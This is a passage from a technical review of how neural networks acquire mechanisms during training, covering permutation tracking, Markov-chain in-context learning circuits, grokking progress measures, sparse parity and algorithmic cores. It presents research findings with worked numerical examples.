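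Early sorting saves a lot of computation and is reasonable if the early pattern reliably predicts the final mechanism. But the detailed comparison of training histories covers only two models. Early sorting would also miss the third candidate, because a network that later discarded parity would already have been classified as parity-associative. The proportions in the later experiments therefore depend partly on the inference from stages to mechanisms and are not an independent test of it.

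How early the difference appears also depends on the length of the lists. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 instructions of each list, then the first 25, the first 50 and finally all 100. After training on 25 instructions, all five predicted both parity and order perfectly at that length, so testing their accuracy on such short lists could not have distinguished them. The groups separated only when training moved from 25 to 50 instructions, where two models extended their predictions to the longer lists and three did not.

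This sorting splits GPT-2 models about evenly between the two types, with or without earlier training on text. Pythia models tended to be associative if they had learned from text first and parity-associative if they had started from random values. Model size made little difference. These proportions replace the even odds assumed in the calculation above. If associative networks were four times as common as parity-associative ones in some model family, the invented ratio of nine would give odds of only nine to four that a network is parity-associative, a probability of 69%.

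### Steering a network towards one type

The researchers also trained some networks to predict only the parity of a list before training them on the main S3 task. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random values then became parity-associative. So did Pythia models already trained on text, which otherwise tended to be associative. Adding a second loss during the main task, which trained an early layer to make parity easy to read, had the same effect.

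In another version, networks first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents made of the six S3 permutations. Each document mixed four "topics", each of which favoured certain permutations. All the networks then became associative. This is surprising because token order carries no information in such documents, so they might have been expected to encourage counting and favour parity. Li and colleagues got the same result with a second set of topics but did not establish the reason. Documents of completely random permutations did not change the proportions of associative and parity networks, so seeing the symbols in advance was not enough to produce the effect.

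The MIT news article *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) quotes Li as saying that models which use a heuristic early in training start to build it into their mechanisms. The parity experiment supports this, since it introduced the heuristic first and the parity-associative pattern followed. The experiment would also count against the third candidate if the finished networks still used parity. Testing that requires patching or probing the networks at the end of training, not sorting them by early accuracy.

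### Networks that stop at parity

In later experiments with smaller transformers, learning often ended at the parity stage. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer networks of about 3 million parameters from random values, also on lists of 100. After the first few positions, these networks predicted the parity well in most runs but did no better than chance among the orders with that parity. When they had the parity right, they had the order right about 33.3% of the time for three objects, 8.3% for four and 1.65% for five, close to the chance rates of 1/3, 1/12 and 1/60. One network for four objects had reached only the ninth position after five million training steps.

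Zhang and Li explain what is special about parity. They prove that, for lists of at least three permutations, parity is the only property of the final order that a network can always compute while ignoring the order of the instructions. Such a network can sometimes do slightly better than chance, because a few lists have the same result in most arrangements. But if all permutations are equally common, its accuracy on lists of length t is at most

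1/f + (1 − 1/f) × √((t + 3)/2^(t+1))

where f is the number of orders with the same parity. For three objects and 17 instructions, this is about 33.9%, hardly more than a third. When Zhang and Li shuffled the instructions in the lists, the networks' predictions beyond the first few positions hardly changed, which is further evidence that they were mostly counting.

If parity is the easiest thing to learn from a list without attending to its order, many kinds of network may learn it first, including ones that never learn the full answer. At 10,000 steps, the curve for a network that would remain at parity could look just like the curve for one about to become parity-associative.

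The smaller networks may have been too shallow for the associative procedure, so their results don't contradict the original one. If each layer combines two stretches, four layers cover only 16 instructions. But depth probably isn't the whole explanation, because a fixed number of layers is in principle enough for three objects. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar partial solution in small transformers, which narrowed the answer to four possibilities on a different set of 60 operations and were right a quarter of the time. In its experiments on parity alone, networks learned parity when they had to give the running answer after every item, and the paper attributes their success to these intermediate targets. Li and colleagues also trained their networks with such targets, so the early parity stage may depend partly on this choice.

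### Other routes to the same answer

Zhang and Li also trained recurrent networks of two common designs, LSTM and GRU, and identified stages from the networks' errors as well as their accuracy. On five objects, the six runs went as follows:

| Network | Orders still possible at each stage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, run 1 | 60, then 10, then 2 | 50.0% |
| LSTM, run 2 | 24, then 6, then 2 | 100% |
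| LSTM, run 3 | 60, then 4 | 48.7% |
| GRU, run 1 | 60, then 12, then 3 | 99.7% |
| GRU, run 2 | 60, then 12, then 3 | 99.96% |
| GRU, run 3 | 60, then 12, then 3 | 33.2% |

The GRUs learned parity first, which left 60 orders. They then learned the position of one object, which left 12, and the position of a second, which left 3. The second LSTM run had no parity stage. Its first stage left 24 orders, the number that would remain if only one object's position were known, and the run finished with perfect accuracy.

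Five of the six networks learned parity first, but this does not justify calling them parity-associative, because they process the list step by step. That makes the sequential procedure a natural candidate here, though it was a poor one for a 12-layer transformer. The same early stage therefore supports different conclusions in different architectures. This stage also depends on the training settings, and with a higher learning rate, all three GRUs stayed at parity.

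Zhang and Li checked directly that the networks used their partial knowledge during a stage, using only the 60 even permutations of five objects, where parity is no help. Six recurrent networks passed through a stage in which they could locate two objects, which left three possible orders. Zhang and Li copied a small part of a network's internal state from one list into its run on another. Over the next 50 positions, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the predictions put the two objects where the inserted state implied. This is better evidence of what the networks were doing at that stage than accuracy near one third. Zhang and Li caution that finding such a grouping of the possible orders does not prove that a network implements the exact rule behind it.

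### Shuffles described in words

Besides the experiments with artificial symbols, Li and colleagues tried S3 lists written in English, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3". Both Pythia models they show had doubling patterns, but the types were the reverse of those most common in the symbolic task. The pretrained model looked parity-associative, while the randomly initialized one looked more like the associative type. A researcher who used the proportions from the symbolic task as starting odds for the English version would have favoured the wrong type for both models.

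MIT reports that the researchers expect similar results from fine-tuning larger models, because size made little difference in their experiments. That may hold for the same symbolic task, but it is less certain for ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined larger language models on descriptions of objects whose states change several times. It found that the models retrieved the relevant information and combined it at the end of the input, rather than building up the state step by step across the text or in local pieces across the layers. Such a model has no obvious use for the parity of a list, so a learning curve that separates the two types on permutations may have no counterpart on these descriptions.

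## Stages that match circuits: predicting the next state of a Markov chain

In the permutation experiments, patching and probing showed which procedure a network resembled, but not which connections carried it out. Researchers have traced the connections at each stage in networks trained on a simpler task, predicting the next state of a Markov chain. For this task, they can also calculate the output each candidate rule would give on any input, so they can check whether a stage identified from the network's outputs corresponds to a single mechanism.

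A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A transition table lists these probabilities. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 256 states. Each chain had ten possible states and a randomly drawn transition table. The number of chains in the training set, K, was fixed within a run and ranged from 8 to 1,024 in the main experiments. Each training sequence came from one of these chains, without a label identifying which one. They also tested the networks on sequences from new chains.

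### Four ways to predict the next state

A network can generalise, which here means estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone, or it can memorise the K transition tables and use the sequence to work out which chain produced it. In either case, it can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four possible rules.

Take a chain with only two states and the sequence ABABBABA. A and B each occur four times, so the state frequencies give B a probability of one half. But the sequence ends in A, and B followed all three of the earlier As. The generalising rules add one to each count, so that an event that has not happened yet still gets some probability:

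P(B) from single states = (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.50

P(B) from pairs = (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80

For the memorising rules, suppose the training set contained two chains. The state changes at each step with probability 0.9 in chain X and 0.5 in chain Y. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so state frequencies cannot distinguish them. The single-state rule therefore gives each chain a weight of one half and averages their tables, which gives B a probability of 0.70. The pairs are more informative because they show that the state changed in six of the seven steps. That sequence has a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or about 0.053, under X and 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, under Y. X therefore gets a weight of 0.87, and B gets a probability of 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.85.

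| Rule | Name in Gibson and colleagues | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | 1-Gen | 0.50 |
| Generalise from pairs | 2-Gen | 0.80 |
| Memorise, identify the chain from single states | 1-Mem | 0.70 |
| Memorise, identify the chain from pairs | 2-Mem | 0.85 |

Memorising works well on sequences from the training chains, because identifying a known chain takes less evidence than estimating a whole table. With 128 chains, 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. On a new chain, memorising can fail however long the sequence is. If A always leads to B in the new chain, 2-Gen's probability for B approaches 1, but 2-Mem's can't exceed the 0.9 in chain X.

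### From three stages to four phases

In the first experiments, reported in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new chain for every training sequence, usually with two or three states, so the networks could not memorise the chains. Their two-layer transformers at first gave every state the same probability, then predicted from the frequencies of single states, and after a long plateau switched quickly to the frequencies of pairs. The finished networks used what the researchers call a statistical induction head. It estimates probabilities from all the states that immediately followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which an ordinary induction head does not do.

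Edelman and colleagues also asked whether the single-state stage helps a network reach the pair rule. They trained some networks on chains in which state frequencies carried no useful information. These networks learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A simplified model with far fewer parameters spent little or no time at the single-state stage, though it could have represented the single-state rule. A network can therefore reach the pair rule with or without this stage. The researchers suggest that the simpler rule may delay learning of the better one. However, changing the chains also changes other features of the training data, so the faster learning does not prove that the simpler rule caused the delay.

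In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a fixed set of chains, which made memorising possible. They distinguished the four rules with two tests of the outputs. In the first, they shuffled the input sequence. This keeps the state frequencies but destroys the pairs, so it should have a large effect only on a network that uses pairs. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables. If the network does not use memorised tables, its predictions should be equally close to both sets.

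Plotted against the number of chains and the amount of training, the results fall into four regions. Park and colleagues call these algorithmic phases, ranges of experimental settings in which one rule describes the network's outputs. A single training run can cross several phases, each of which appears as a stage.

### Matching plateaus to rules

Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases. At almost every value of K, the outputs early in training were closest to 1-Gen. With few chains, the training loss then flattened briefly near the loss of 1-Mem before falling gradually to that of 2-Mem. With many chains, it dropped abruptly to the loss of 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it first dropped to the loss of 2-Gen and later moved down towards that of 2-Mem.

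Matching losses is a fairly weak test here too. On training sequences of a fixed length, 1-Mem's loss rises with the number of chains, while 2-Gen's hardly changes. The two losses are equal at some number of chains, where a plateau at that loss would fit either rule. The loss on new chains would help to tell them apart, since 1-Mem has not memorised those chains' tables.

The researchers therefore also compared the outputs directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a rule gives the states probabilities p and the network gives them probabilities q, the divergence is

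D = sum over states of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. If a network gives B a probability of 0.78 after ABABBABA, the divergence is about 0.001 from 2-Gen, 0.016 from 2-Mem, 0.017 from 1-Mem and 0.19 from 1-Gen. One sequence is weak evidence, so Gibson and colleagues averaged over many positions and sequences, weighting training chains and new ones equally. By this measure, the outputs were close to one of the four rules for almost all of training.

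### Where outputs and attention fall short

With many chains, the divergence did not clearly separate 1-Gen from 1-Mem. Both rules then give every state a fairly similar probability, so networks early in training looked similar to both. For 1-Mem, this is plausible because the state frequencies fit many chains about equally well, and an average over many random tables is fairly uniform.

The researchers also measured how much the first attention layer attended to the previous state and how closely the second layer behaved like an induction head. For each layer, they calculated the effective number of positions it attended to, which is 1 if all the attention goes to one position and 256 if it is spread evenly over 256 positions.

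| Phase | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | spread widely | does not separate it from 1-Mem |
| 1-Mem | spread widely | does not separate it from 1-Gen |
| 2-Gen | mostly on the previous state | on states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| 2-Mem | mostly on the previous state | spread widely |

These measures separate the two pair-based phases from each other, but not the two single-state phases. Both single-state rules use the state frequencies, which the first layer provides by averaging over the whole sequence. The rules differ in how the network then uses that average.

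To find that difference, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They replaced what passed along one connection with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections with the largest effects, removed the rest at once, and then added or removed single connections to test whether the remaining circuit was sufficient and necessary.

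In the 1-Gen circuit, the first MLP converts the state frequencies directly into a prediction, and the current state has almost no influence. In the 1-Mem circuit, the two MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state to retrieve probabilities from a memorised table.

Well-chosen inputs could also reveal this difference, though an average over many random sequences may hide it. ABABBAAB contains as many As and Bs as ABABBABA but ends in B. With chains X and Y as before, 1-Gen still gives B a probability of 0.50, while the probability 1-Mem gives B falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Unlike any test of outputs, circuit tracing also shows which parts of the network cause the difference.

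### Two circuits that use pairs

In the 2-Gen phase, the network has a statistical induction head. The first attention layer adds the previous state to each position. In the example, the second layer would then attend to the three Bs that followed an A and average the information there. The traced circuit also passes much of this information through the first MLP, although an induction head does not need an MLP.

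The 2-Mem circuit begins in the same way but does not look for matches. The first MLP converts each neighbouring pair into a vector, λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The second MLP combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

Here ψ stands for the calculation in the second MLP, and φ is called a task vector because it represents which chain the network has identified.

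The first MLP is essential because λ cannot be the sum of one vector for each state in the pair. If it were, the pairs AB and BA would have the same average as AA and BB, so averaging would lose the information about which states follow each other.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by patching. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another. The network then made its prediction by applying the first chain's table to the current state of the second sequence. Simple probes also showed that the task vectors represented the likely identity of the chain better than they represented the pair frequencies. This is good evidence that the network used memorised tables.

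For larger numbers of chains (K = 64 and K = 128), the selected connections did not reproduce the network's behaviour well, and the researchers had to add many more to recover it. Patching the task vector still worked, so the general account may hold even though the circuit leaves out important connections.

### The memorising circuit can also generalise

The second kind of circuit can generalise as well as memorise. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that could only convert pairs into vectors, average them and decode the result. It could not form an induction head. When they trained it on very many chains, it came close to the loss of 2-Gen on both training chains and new ones, provided the task vector had roughly 100 or more entries, enough to hold all 10 × 10 probabilities in a transition table. With few chains, the same network memorised, even when the task vector was large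 enough for a full table.

They also made the second attention layer of a full transformer average evenly over the sequence, which rules out an induction head. All four phases still appeared once the network's internal vectors had about 100 entries. In the main experiments, where the vectors had 64 entries, 2-Gen depended on an induction head.

A drop to the 2-Gen loss is therefore good evidence that the network uses the 2-Gen rule, but it does not show which circuit implements the rule. Even outputs that matched 2-Gen's perfectly would be consistent with either circuit. To infer an induction head from such a match, a researcher has to know that the architecture rules out the other circuit or makes it unlikely, or examine the network's internals.

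### Which rule comes first

Networks trained on more than about 94 chains formed an induction head and so generalised from pairs at some point in training, while those trained on fewer went from 1-Gen to memorising without ever doing so. Near this threshold, the outcome also depended on the seed. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds at K = 94, some formed an induction head early and others still had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

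They explain this as a race. Suppose two circuits, a and b, give the correct next state probabilities p(a) and p(b), and the network mixes them:

p = g × p(a) + (1 − g) × p(b)

The weight g lies between 0 and 1. Gradient descent raises g when p(a) is larger than p(b). If the circuits use separate parameters, the learning signal for circuit a is proportional to g and the signal for b is proportional to 1 − g. A circuit that is ahead early therefore gets more weight and learns faster, while the other learns more slowly. The early leader can end up with most of the weight even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

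More chains take longer to memorise, but the time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on the number of chains, K. The induction head should therefore form first when K is above some threshold. To test this, the researchers slowed the rate at which the first layer learns to attend to the previous state to a tenth of normal, and the threshold approximately doubled. In a second experiment, they gave the network the identity of the chain behind each sequence, which made memorising faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

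The first experiment is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning, not what the network can compute. Telling the network the chain's identity speeds up memorising but also makes the task easier, since the network no longer has to identify the chain. Assuming separate parameters is a simplification, because the traced 1-Mem and 2-Gen circuits share the first attention layer and both MLPs.

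### Generalisation that later disappears

A network that forms an induction head first may later stop relying on it. 2-Mem has a lower loss than 2-Gen on the training chains, so further training can still favour memorising. When the number of training chains was between about 94 and a second, much higher threshold, networks predicted well on new chains for a while, then got worse as they memorised the training chains. Researchers call this transient in-context learning. An early checkpoint would then suggest the wrong mechanism for the finished network, as with the Pizza-like pattern that faded in one modular-addition run.

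Gibson and colleagues estimate that the second threshold is about 7,000 chains. They measured how long it took, after the drop to 2-Gen, for the training loss to fall below the 2-Gen loss. This time grew roughly as

time ∝ 1/(7,000 − K)²

Ignoring an offset in the fit, the wait would be about four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000. Above the threshold, networks should generalise from pairs indefinitely. This is hard to check directly, because a network that has not started to memorise might still do so with more training.

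A second estimate comes from counting memorised chains. With more than about 256 chains, networks memorised only some of them, and a straight line fitted to the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree reasonably well, though both depend on extrapolation. Partial memorisation makes it harder to give a network a single label, because the network can do better than 2-Gen on some training chains but not on others.

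The researchers attribute the second threshold to limited capacity rather than a race. In the smaller network without an induction head, removing a hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the corresponding threshold about tenfold, while changing the depth of the first MLP had little effect. Retrieving the right table therefore seems harder than representing the pairs that identify it.

### Predicting when the induction head appears

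Gibson and colleagues also derived how long a network takes to go from 1-Gen to 2-Gen when the number of chains is unlimited. They simplified the transformer until two quantities dominated its training: δ, the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of the matching in the second layer. On the single-state plateau, both are near zero, and neither helps much without the other. This resembles the linear network with two weights, which also learned slowly near a saddle.

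In a rough calculation, the loss depends mainly on the product βδ, so it would fall equally whether β and δ both became positive or both became negative. This does not explain why networks reliably form an induction head. A more careful calculation gives two small biases towards positive values. The first arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which pushes the first layer towards attending to the previous state. The second arises because the current state appears slightly more often than expected at the earlier positions that the second layer should match.

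If the network predicts only the state after a full sequence of length N, these biases imply that

time to the induction head ∝ N/ln N

If the network predicts after every state, the length of the plateau is proportional to N/(ln N)². Going from 256 to 1,024 states would therefore make the plateau about 3.2 times as long in the first case and 2.6 times as long in the second. The researchers tested the mechanism by randomly replacing the second-to-last state, which removes the first bias. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly.

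The formula held in the simplified network and in some larger ones, but not with every training method. In one design, the time hardly depended on sequence length when the network was trained with the optimiser AdamW and made predictions after every state. The formula also failed for networks with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent the distance between tokens. The main experiments used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the formula does not predict how long the plateaus last in the networks whose circuits the researchers traced. The formula is better evidence of why the drop is abrupt than of when it will occur in a standard transformer.

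### Competitors that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) describe a network that did not simply build two separate mechanisms and discard one, as the race between circuits might suggest. Their two-layer transformer saw images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third. During training, one of the first two characters always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout.

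A network can copy the label of the matching character in the input, which is in-context learning, or it can store the labels in its parameters. Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input to see which strategy dominated. If the characters X and Y had labels 24 and 25 in training, the input now gave X the label 25 and Y the label 24. A network that copies from the input then outputs 25 for X, while a network that uses its stored labels outputs 24.

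The networks first copied from the input and later relied on stored labels. At that stage, they did well only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the input, even next to the wrong character. Otherwise they did hardly better than chance. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. In effect, the network uses the stored pairs to choose between the labels in the input.

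The second layer hardly changed when the network switched strategies. While the network copied from the input, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token and heads in the second worked as induction heads. As the network moved to stored labels, the first-layer heads switched to attending to their own position. To check that the second layer had stayed much the same, the researchers combined the first layer from each checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. After an initial period, the combined networks behaved almost exactly as the original had at that checkpoint. Finding an induction head in the second layer would therefore not show that the finished network still learned from its input.

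Singh and colleagues argue that the strategies cooperate as well as compete, which they call "coopetition". In their account, as the stored-label strategy slowly develops, it helps form the second layer, and in-context learning can then appear quickly by using that layer. The stored-label strategy later takes over because it suits the training task better. When the researchers used the same image for the third character and its match in the input, this advantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted.

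Training history also helps explain an odd feature of the finished network. A one-layer transformer can learn the stored-label strategy, but the two-layer network's version depended heavily on its first layer. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to how the second layer selects positions, accuracy on a test of this strategy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (chance was 50%). A plausible reason is that the network reused parts from an earlier strategy, which someone who looked only at the finished network might not see.

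### Explaining the order from outputs alone

Other explanations of strategy order do not depend on tracing circuits. Park and colleagues described each checkpoint as a mixture of the four rules, with weights that add up to 1. They chose the weights that best reproduced the network's predictions on the training chains, and the fit was almost perfect. The same weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. In one run, the weights showed the network switching rules while the training loss fell smoothly.

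The mixture can fit the network's outputs well even if the network does not contain four parts and add up their answers. After ABABBABA, a mixture of two-thirds 2-Gen and one-third 1-Gen gives B a probability of 0.70, the same as 1-Mem alone. Fitting many sequences at once rules out most such coincidences, but the mixture weights still describe only the outputs. Park and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct training tables from its MLP neurons when the outputs indicated memorising, but not when they indicated generalising from pairs.

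Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict the order of strategies without using circuits at all. A rational account of this kind asks which rule a learner should prefer, given its data and a preference for simplicity. In its simplest form, the comparison after n predictions is

support for memorising = n × (loss of 2-Gen − loss of 2-Mem) − (extra complexity of 2-Mem)

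Suppose 2-Mem's loss is lower by 0.01 per prediction and its extra complexity is 5,000 in the same units (both numbers are invented). Generalising is then preferable for the first 500,000 predictions, and memorising is preferable after that. Doubling the number of chains doubles the number of tables to store, which roughly doubles the extra complexity and delays the change to about a million predictions. This gives a reason for transient generalisation but doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible.

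The explanation based on a race between circuits predicts more because it makes a stronger claim about the inside of the network. Slowing down one attention pattern changes neither the data nor the functions the network can compute, so a comparison of loss and complexity alone can't explain why this doubles the threshold. It also can't explain why networks trained on the same chains with different seeds followed different paths near the threshold. A rational account could include such effects by counting how hard a rule is to learn as part of its complexity, but that complexity would then depend on how the network learns as well as on the rule.

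The explanations also lead to different predictions about interventions. An account based on outputs would group a transformer that uses an induction head with one that generalises through a task vector, and it could correctly predict how both would perform on new chains. But forcing the second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence would stop the induction-head network from finding matches, and it should hardly affect the task-vector network, which already averages over the sequence.

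## Sudden changes in behaviour and gradual changes inside

A researcher who watches only a network's answers will date a new mechanism to when the answers change, which may be long after the mechanism began to form. The best-known case is grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power and others first reported it in 2022, in small transformers that learned arithmetic and similar tasks.

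In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined what happens inside such a network before its test accuracy rises. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) for training and the rest for testing. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the loss. The network soon got every training question right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

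In these accuracy curves, the network seems to memorise the training pairs, make no progress for thousands of epochs and then suddenly learn the rule.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues first worked out the mechanism of the trained network. They concluded that it adds angles on circles (the Clock rule), using five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). They then used this to define two progress measures, quantities that track how far a known mechanism has formed.

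For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid. A Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b. The Clock rule needs only 20 of these waves, the ones that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies.

Restricted loss is the network's loss with everything deleted except these 20 waves and a constant. It is low only if the Clock mechanism can find the answers by itself. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs with only the key frequencies deleted. It is low if the network can still answer the training questions without the Clock mechanism. Memorising a table doesn't favour particular waves, so a memorised table should be spread over all of them, and deleting a few should hardly damage it.

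The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | flat | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the losses on training and test pairs hardly changed. But the falling restricted loss shows that the Clock mechanism was getting better at answering on its own, and the rising excluded loss shows that the network was getting worse at answering the training questions without it. The network was therefore replacing one way of answering these questions with another while its answers stayed the same.

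Test accuracy can lag behind the gradual changes inside a network because the Clock mechanism and the memorised table add to the same logits. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the Clock mechanism raises the right answer's logit by g and the table raises a wrong answer's logit by m. If g rises steadily from 0 to 6 while m falls steadily from 6 to 0, the network gives the wrong answer until both reach 3, and the right one afterwards. If many pairs cross this point at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though neither mechanism changed suddenly.

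This cannot be the whole explanation, because the test loss also dropped suddenly, whereas in the example it would fall fairly steadily. The internal change sped up at the end. The restricted loss bends where the test loss begins to drop, and the sum of the squared weights fell more sharply during cleanup than before. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which removes the memorised table once the network no longer needs it. Their curves are strong evidence that the mechanism began to form thousands of epochs before the behaviour changed, but they don't show that it formed steadily.

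### Mechanisms that these measures miss

As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone who didn't know about the circles would have no reason to keep those 20 waves and delete the rest, so the measures cannot reveal a mechanism that nobody has described.

The restricted and excluded losses can also misrepresent a mechanism that the network used early in training and then dropped. According to *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), circles of different frequencies compete while a network learns modular addition, and only some survive. Suppose a network relied on a circle with frequency 20 at epoch 3,000 and later lost it. Calculating the restricted loss would remove this circle and so understate what the network could do at that point. The circle would remain in the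 excluded loss, where its contribution would look like memorisation.

The measures also don't fully identify the mechanism they track. The restricted loss would fall for a Pizza network too, because the Pizza rule's logits also contain waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task and cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

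A long plateau followed by a sudden rise might also come from luck, if the network tries solutions at random, with no progress to measure, until it happens on the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a task that seems to force a network to guess.

The input is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in k hidden positions is odd or even. With 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess that includes two of the right positions and one wrong one predicts the label no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a nearly right guess from a completely wrong one. Most of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained stayed near 50% error for a long time and then improved rapidly.

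Several observations are evidence against blind search. If each step were an independent guess, the first step would be the most likely to succeed and some runs would finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples took similar times, whereas a search driven by random examples should vary more. Blind search should also be faster in a wider network, which can try more possibilities at once, but beyond a certain width, adding units hardly helped. On small versions of the task, training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that depended on k. A blind search through possible weights would take exponentially longer as n grew, no matter how few positions mattered.

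The alternative is that the gradient favours the right positions from the start, though only slightly. Take five bits, written as +1 or −1, with the label equal to the product of the first two. Start with a single neuron that adds up all five bits with weights of 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Under a simple loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the slope for each weight is

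−average of (label × bit × [1 if the sum is positive, otherwise 0])

The slope is about −0.19 for each of the first two weights and +0.06 for each of the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights that matter and lowers the rest, even though the neuron cannot yet compute the right label. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two slopes a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks as the number of bits grows, so noise hides it in any small batch of examples, but many small steps in the same direction add up.

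"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" proves that a simplified network learns in this way and spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%. The proof for ordinary networks requires special starting weights and very large batches, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental.

To make the progress visible, they used the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

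ρ = max over i of |w(i, now) − w(i, start)|

This measure grew during the plateau and behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. Unlike restricted loss, it can be calculated before anyone knows the solution. But it shows only that some weight is moving consistently. A researcher still has to know the hidden positions to confirm that the growing weights belong to them.

### Cores that form and then spread

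To calculate restricted loss, researchers first had to work out the mechanism by hand. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) introduces a more automatic method. It looks for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in a layer's internal states that is necessary and sufficient for a task. The researcher has to specify the task and the relevant outputs, but not a candidate rule.

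The method combines how much the internal states vary along a direction across inputs (variation) with how much the outputs would change if the state moved along it (sensitivity). In a simplified case, the score is the product of the two, so a direction with a variation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with a variation of 2 and a sensitivity of 3 scores 6. The full calculation finds the combinations of directions that score highest on both together.

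Schiffman then tests the highest-scoring directions with two ablations, keeping only the core to see whether it is sufficient and removing the core to see whether accuracy falls to about chance.

In three two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 53, a compact core passed both tests at around epoch 800, when test accuracy jumped. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that turned the average core state for each answer into the state for the next answer. At grokking, this matrix became a set of rotations, as expected if the answers lie on circles. Schiffman did not build circles into the method, so this result is good independent support for the earlier account.

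Schiffman's ablations measure accuracy on unseen pairs. While this accuracy is at chance, removing a half-formed core cannot lower it. The tests therefore show when the core begins to control test behaviour, not when it starts to form. A core that appears in them only at grokking is consistent with the result of Nanda and colleagues, whose circuit formed much earlier.

When Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of different rotations approached 26, the maximum for this modulus. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but Schiffman had to remove more and more dimensions to destroy performance, because the networks had acquired spare copies of the same computation. When Schiffman turned weight decay off at epoch 900 in duplicates of the networks, the cores stayed compact.

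Weight decay can make a mechanism more elaborate because it penalises the squares of the parameters. If one circle of strength 1 is enough to perform the task, the penalty is 1² = 1. If four equally useful circles of strength ¼ perform it together, the penalty is 4 × (¼)² = ¼. Once the network has learned the task, weight decay therefore favours spreading the work over many circles.

Someone who examined only a late checkpoint might conclude that the rule requires two dozen circles. Or they might remove one circle, see no effect and conclude that the network doesn't use it. Testing for sufficiency as well as necessity helps avoid both mistakes. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay to zero soon after a network has learned a task, while its mechanism is still compact. But this produces a different final network. If developers deploy the one with the spare copies, an account of the early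 core describes only part of it.

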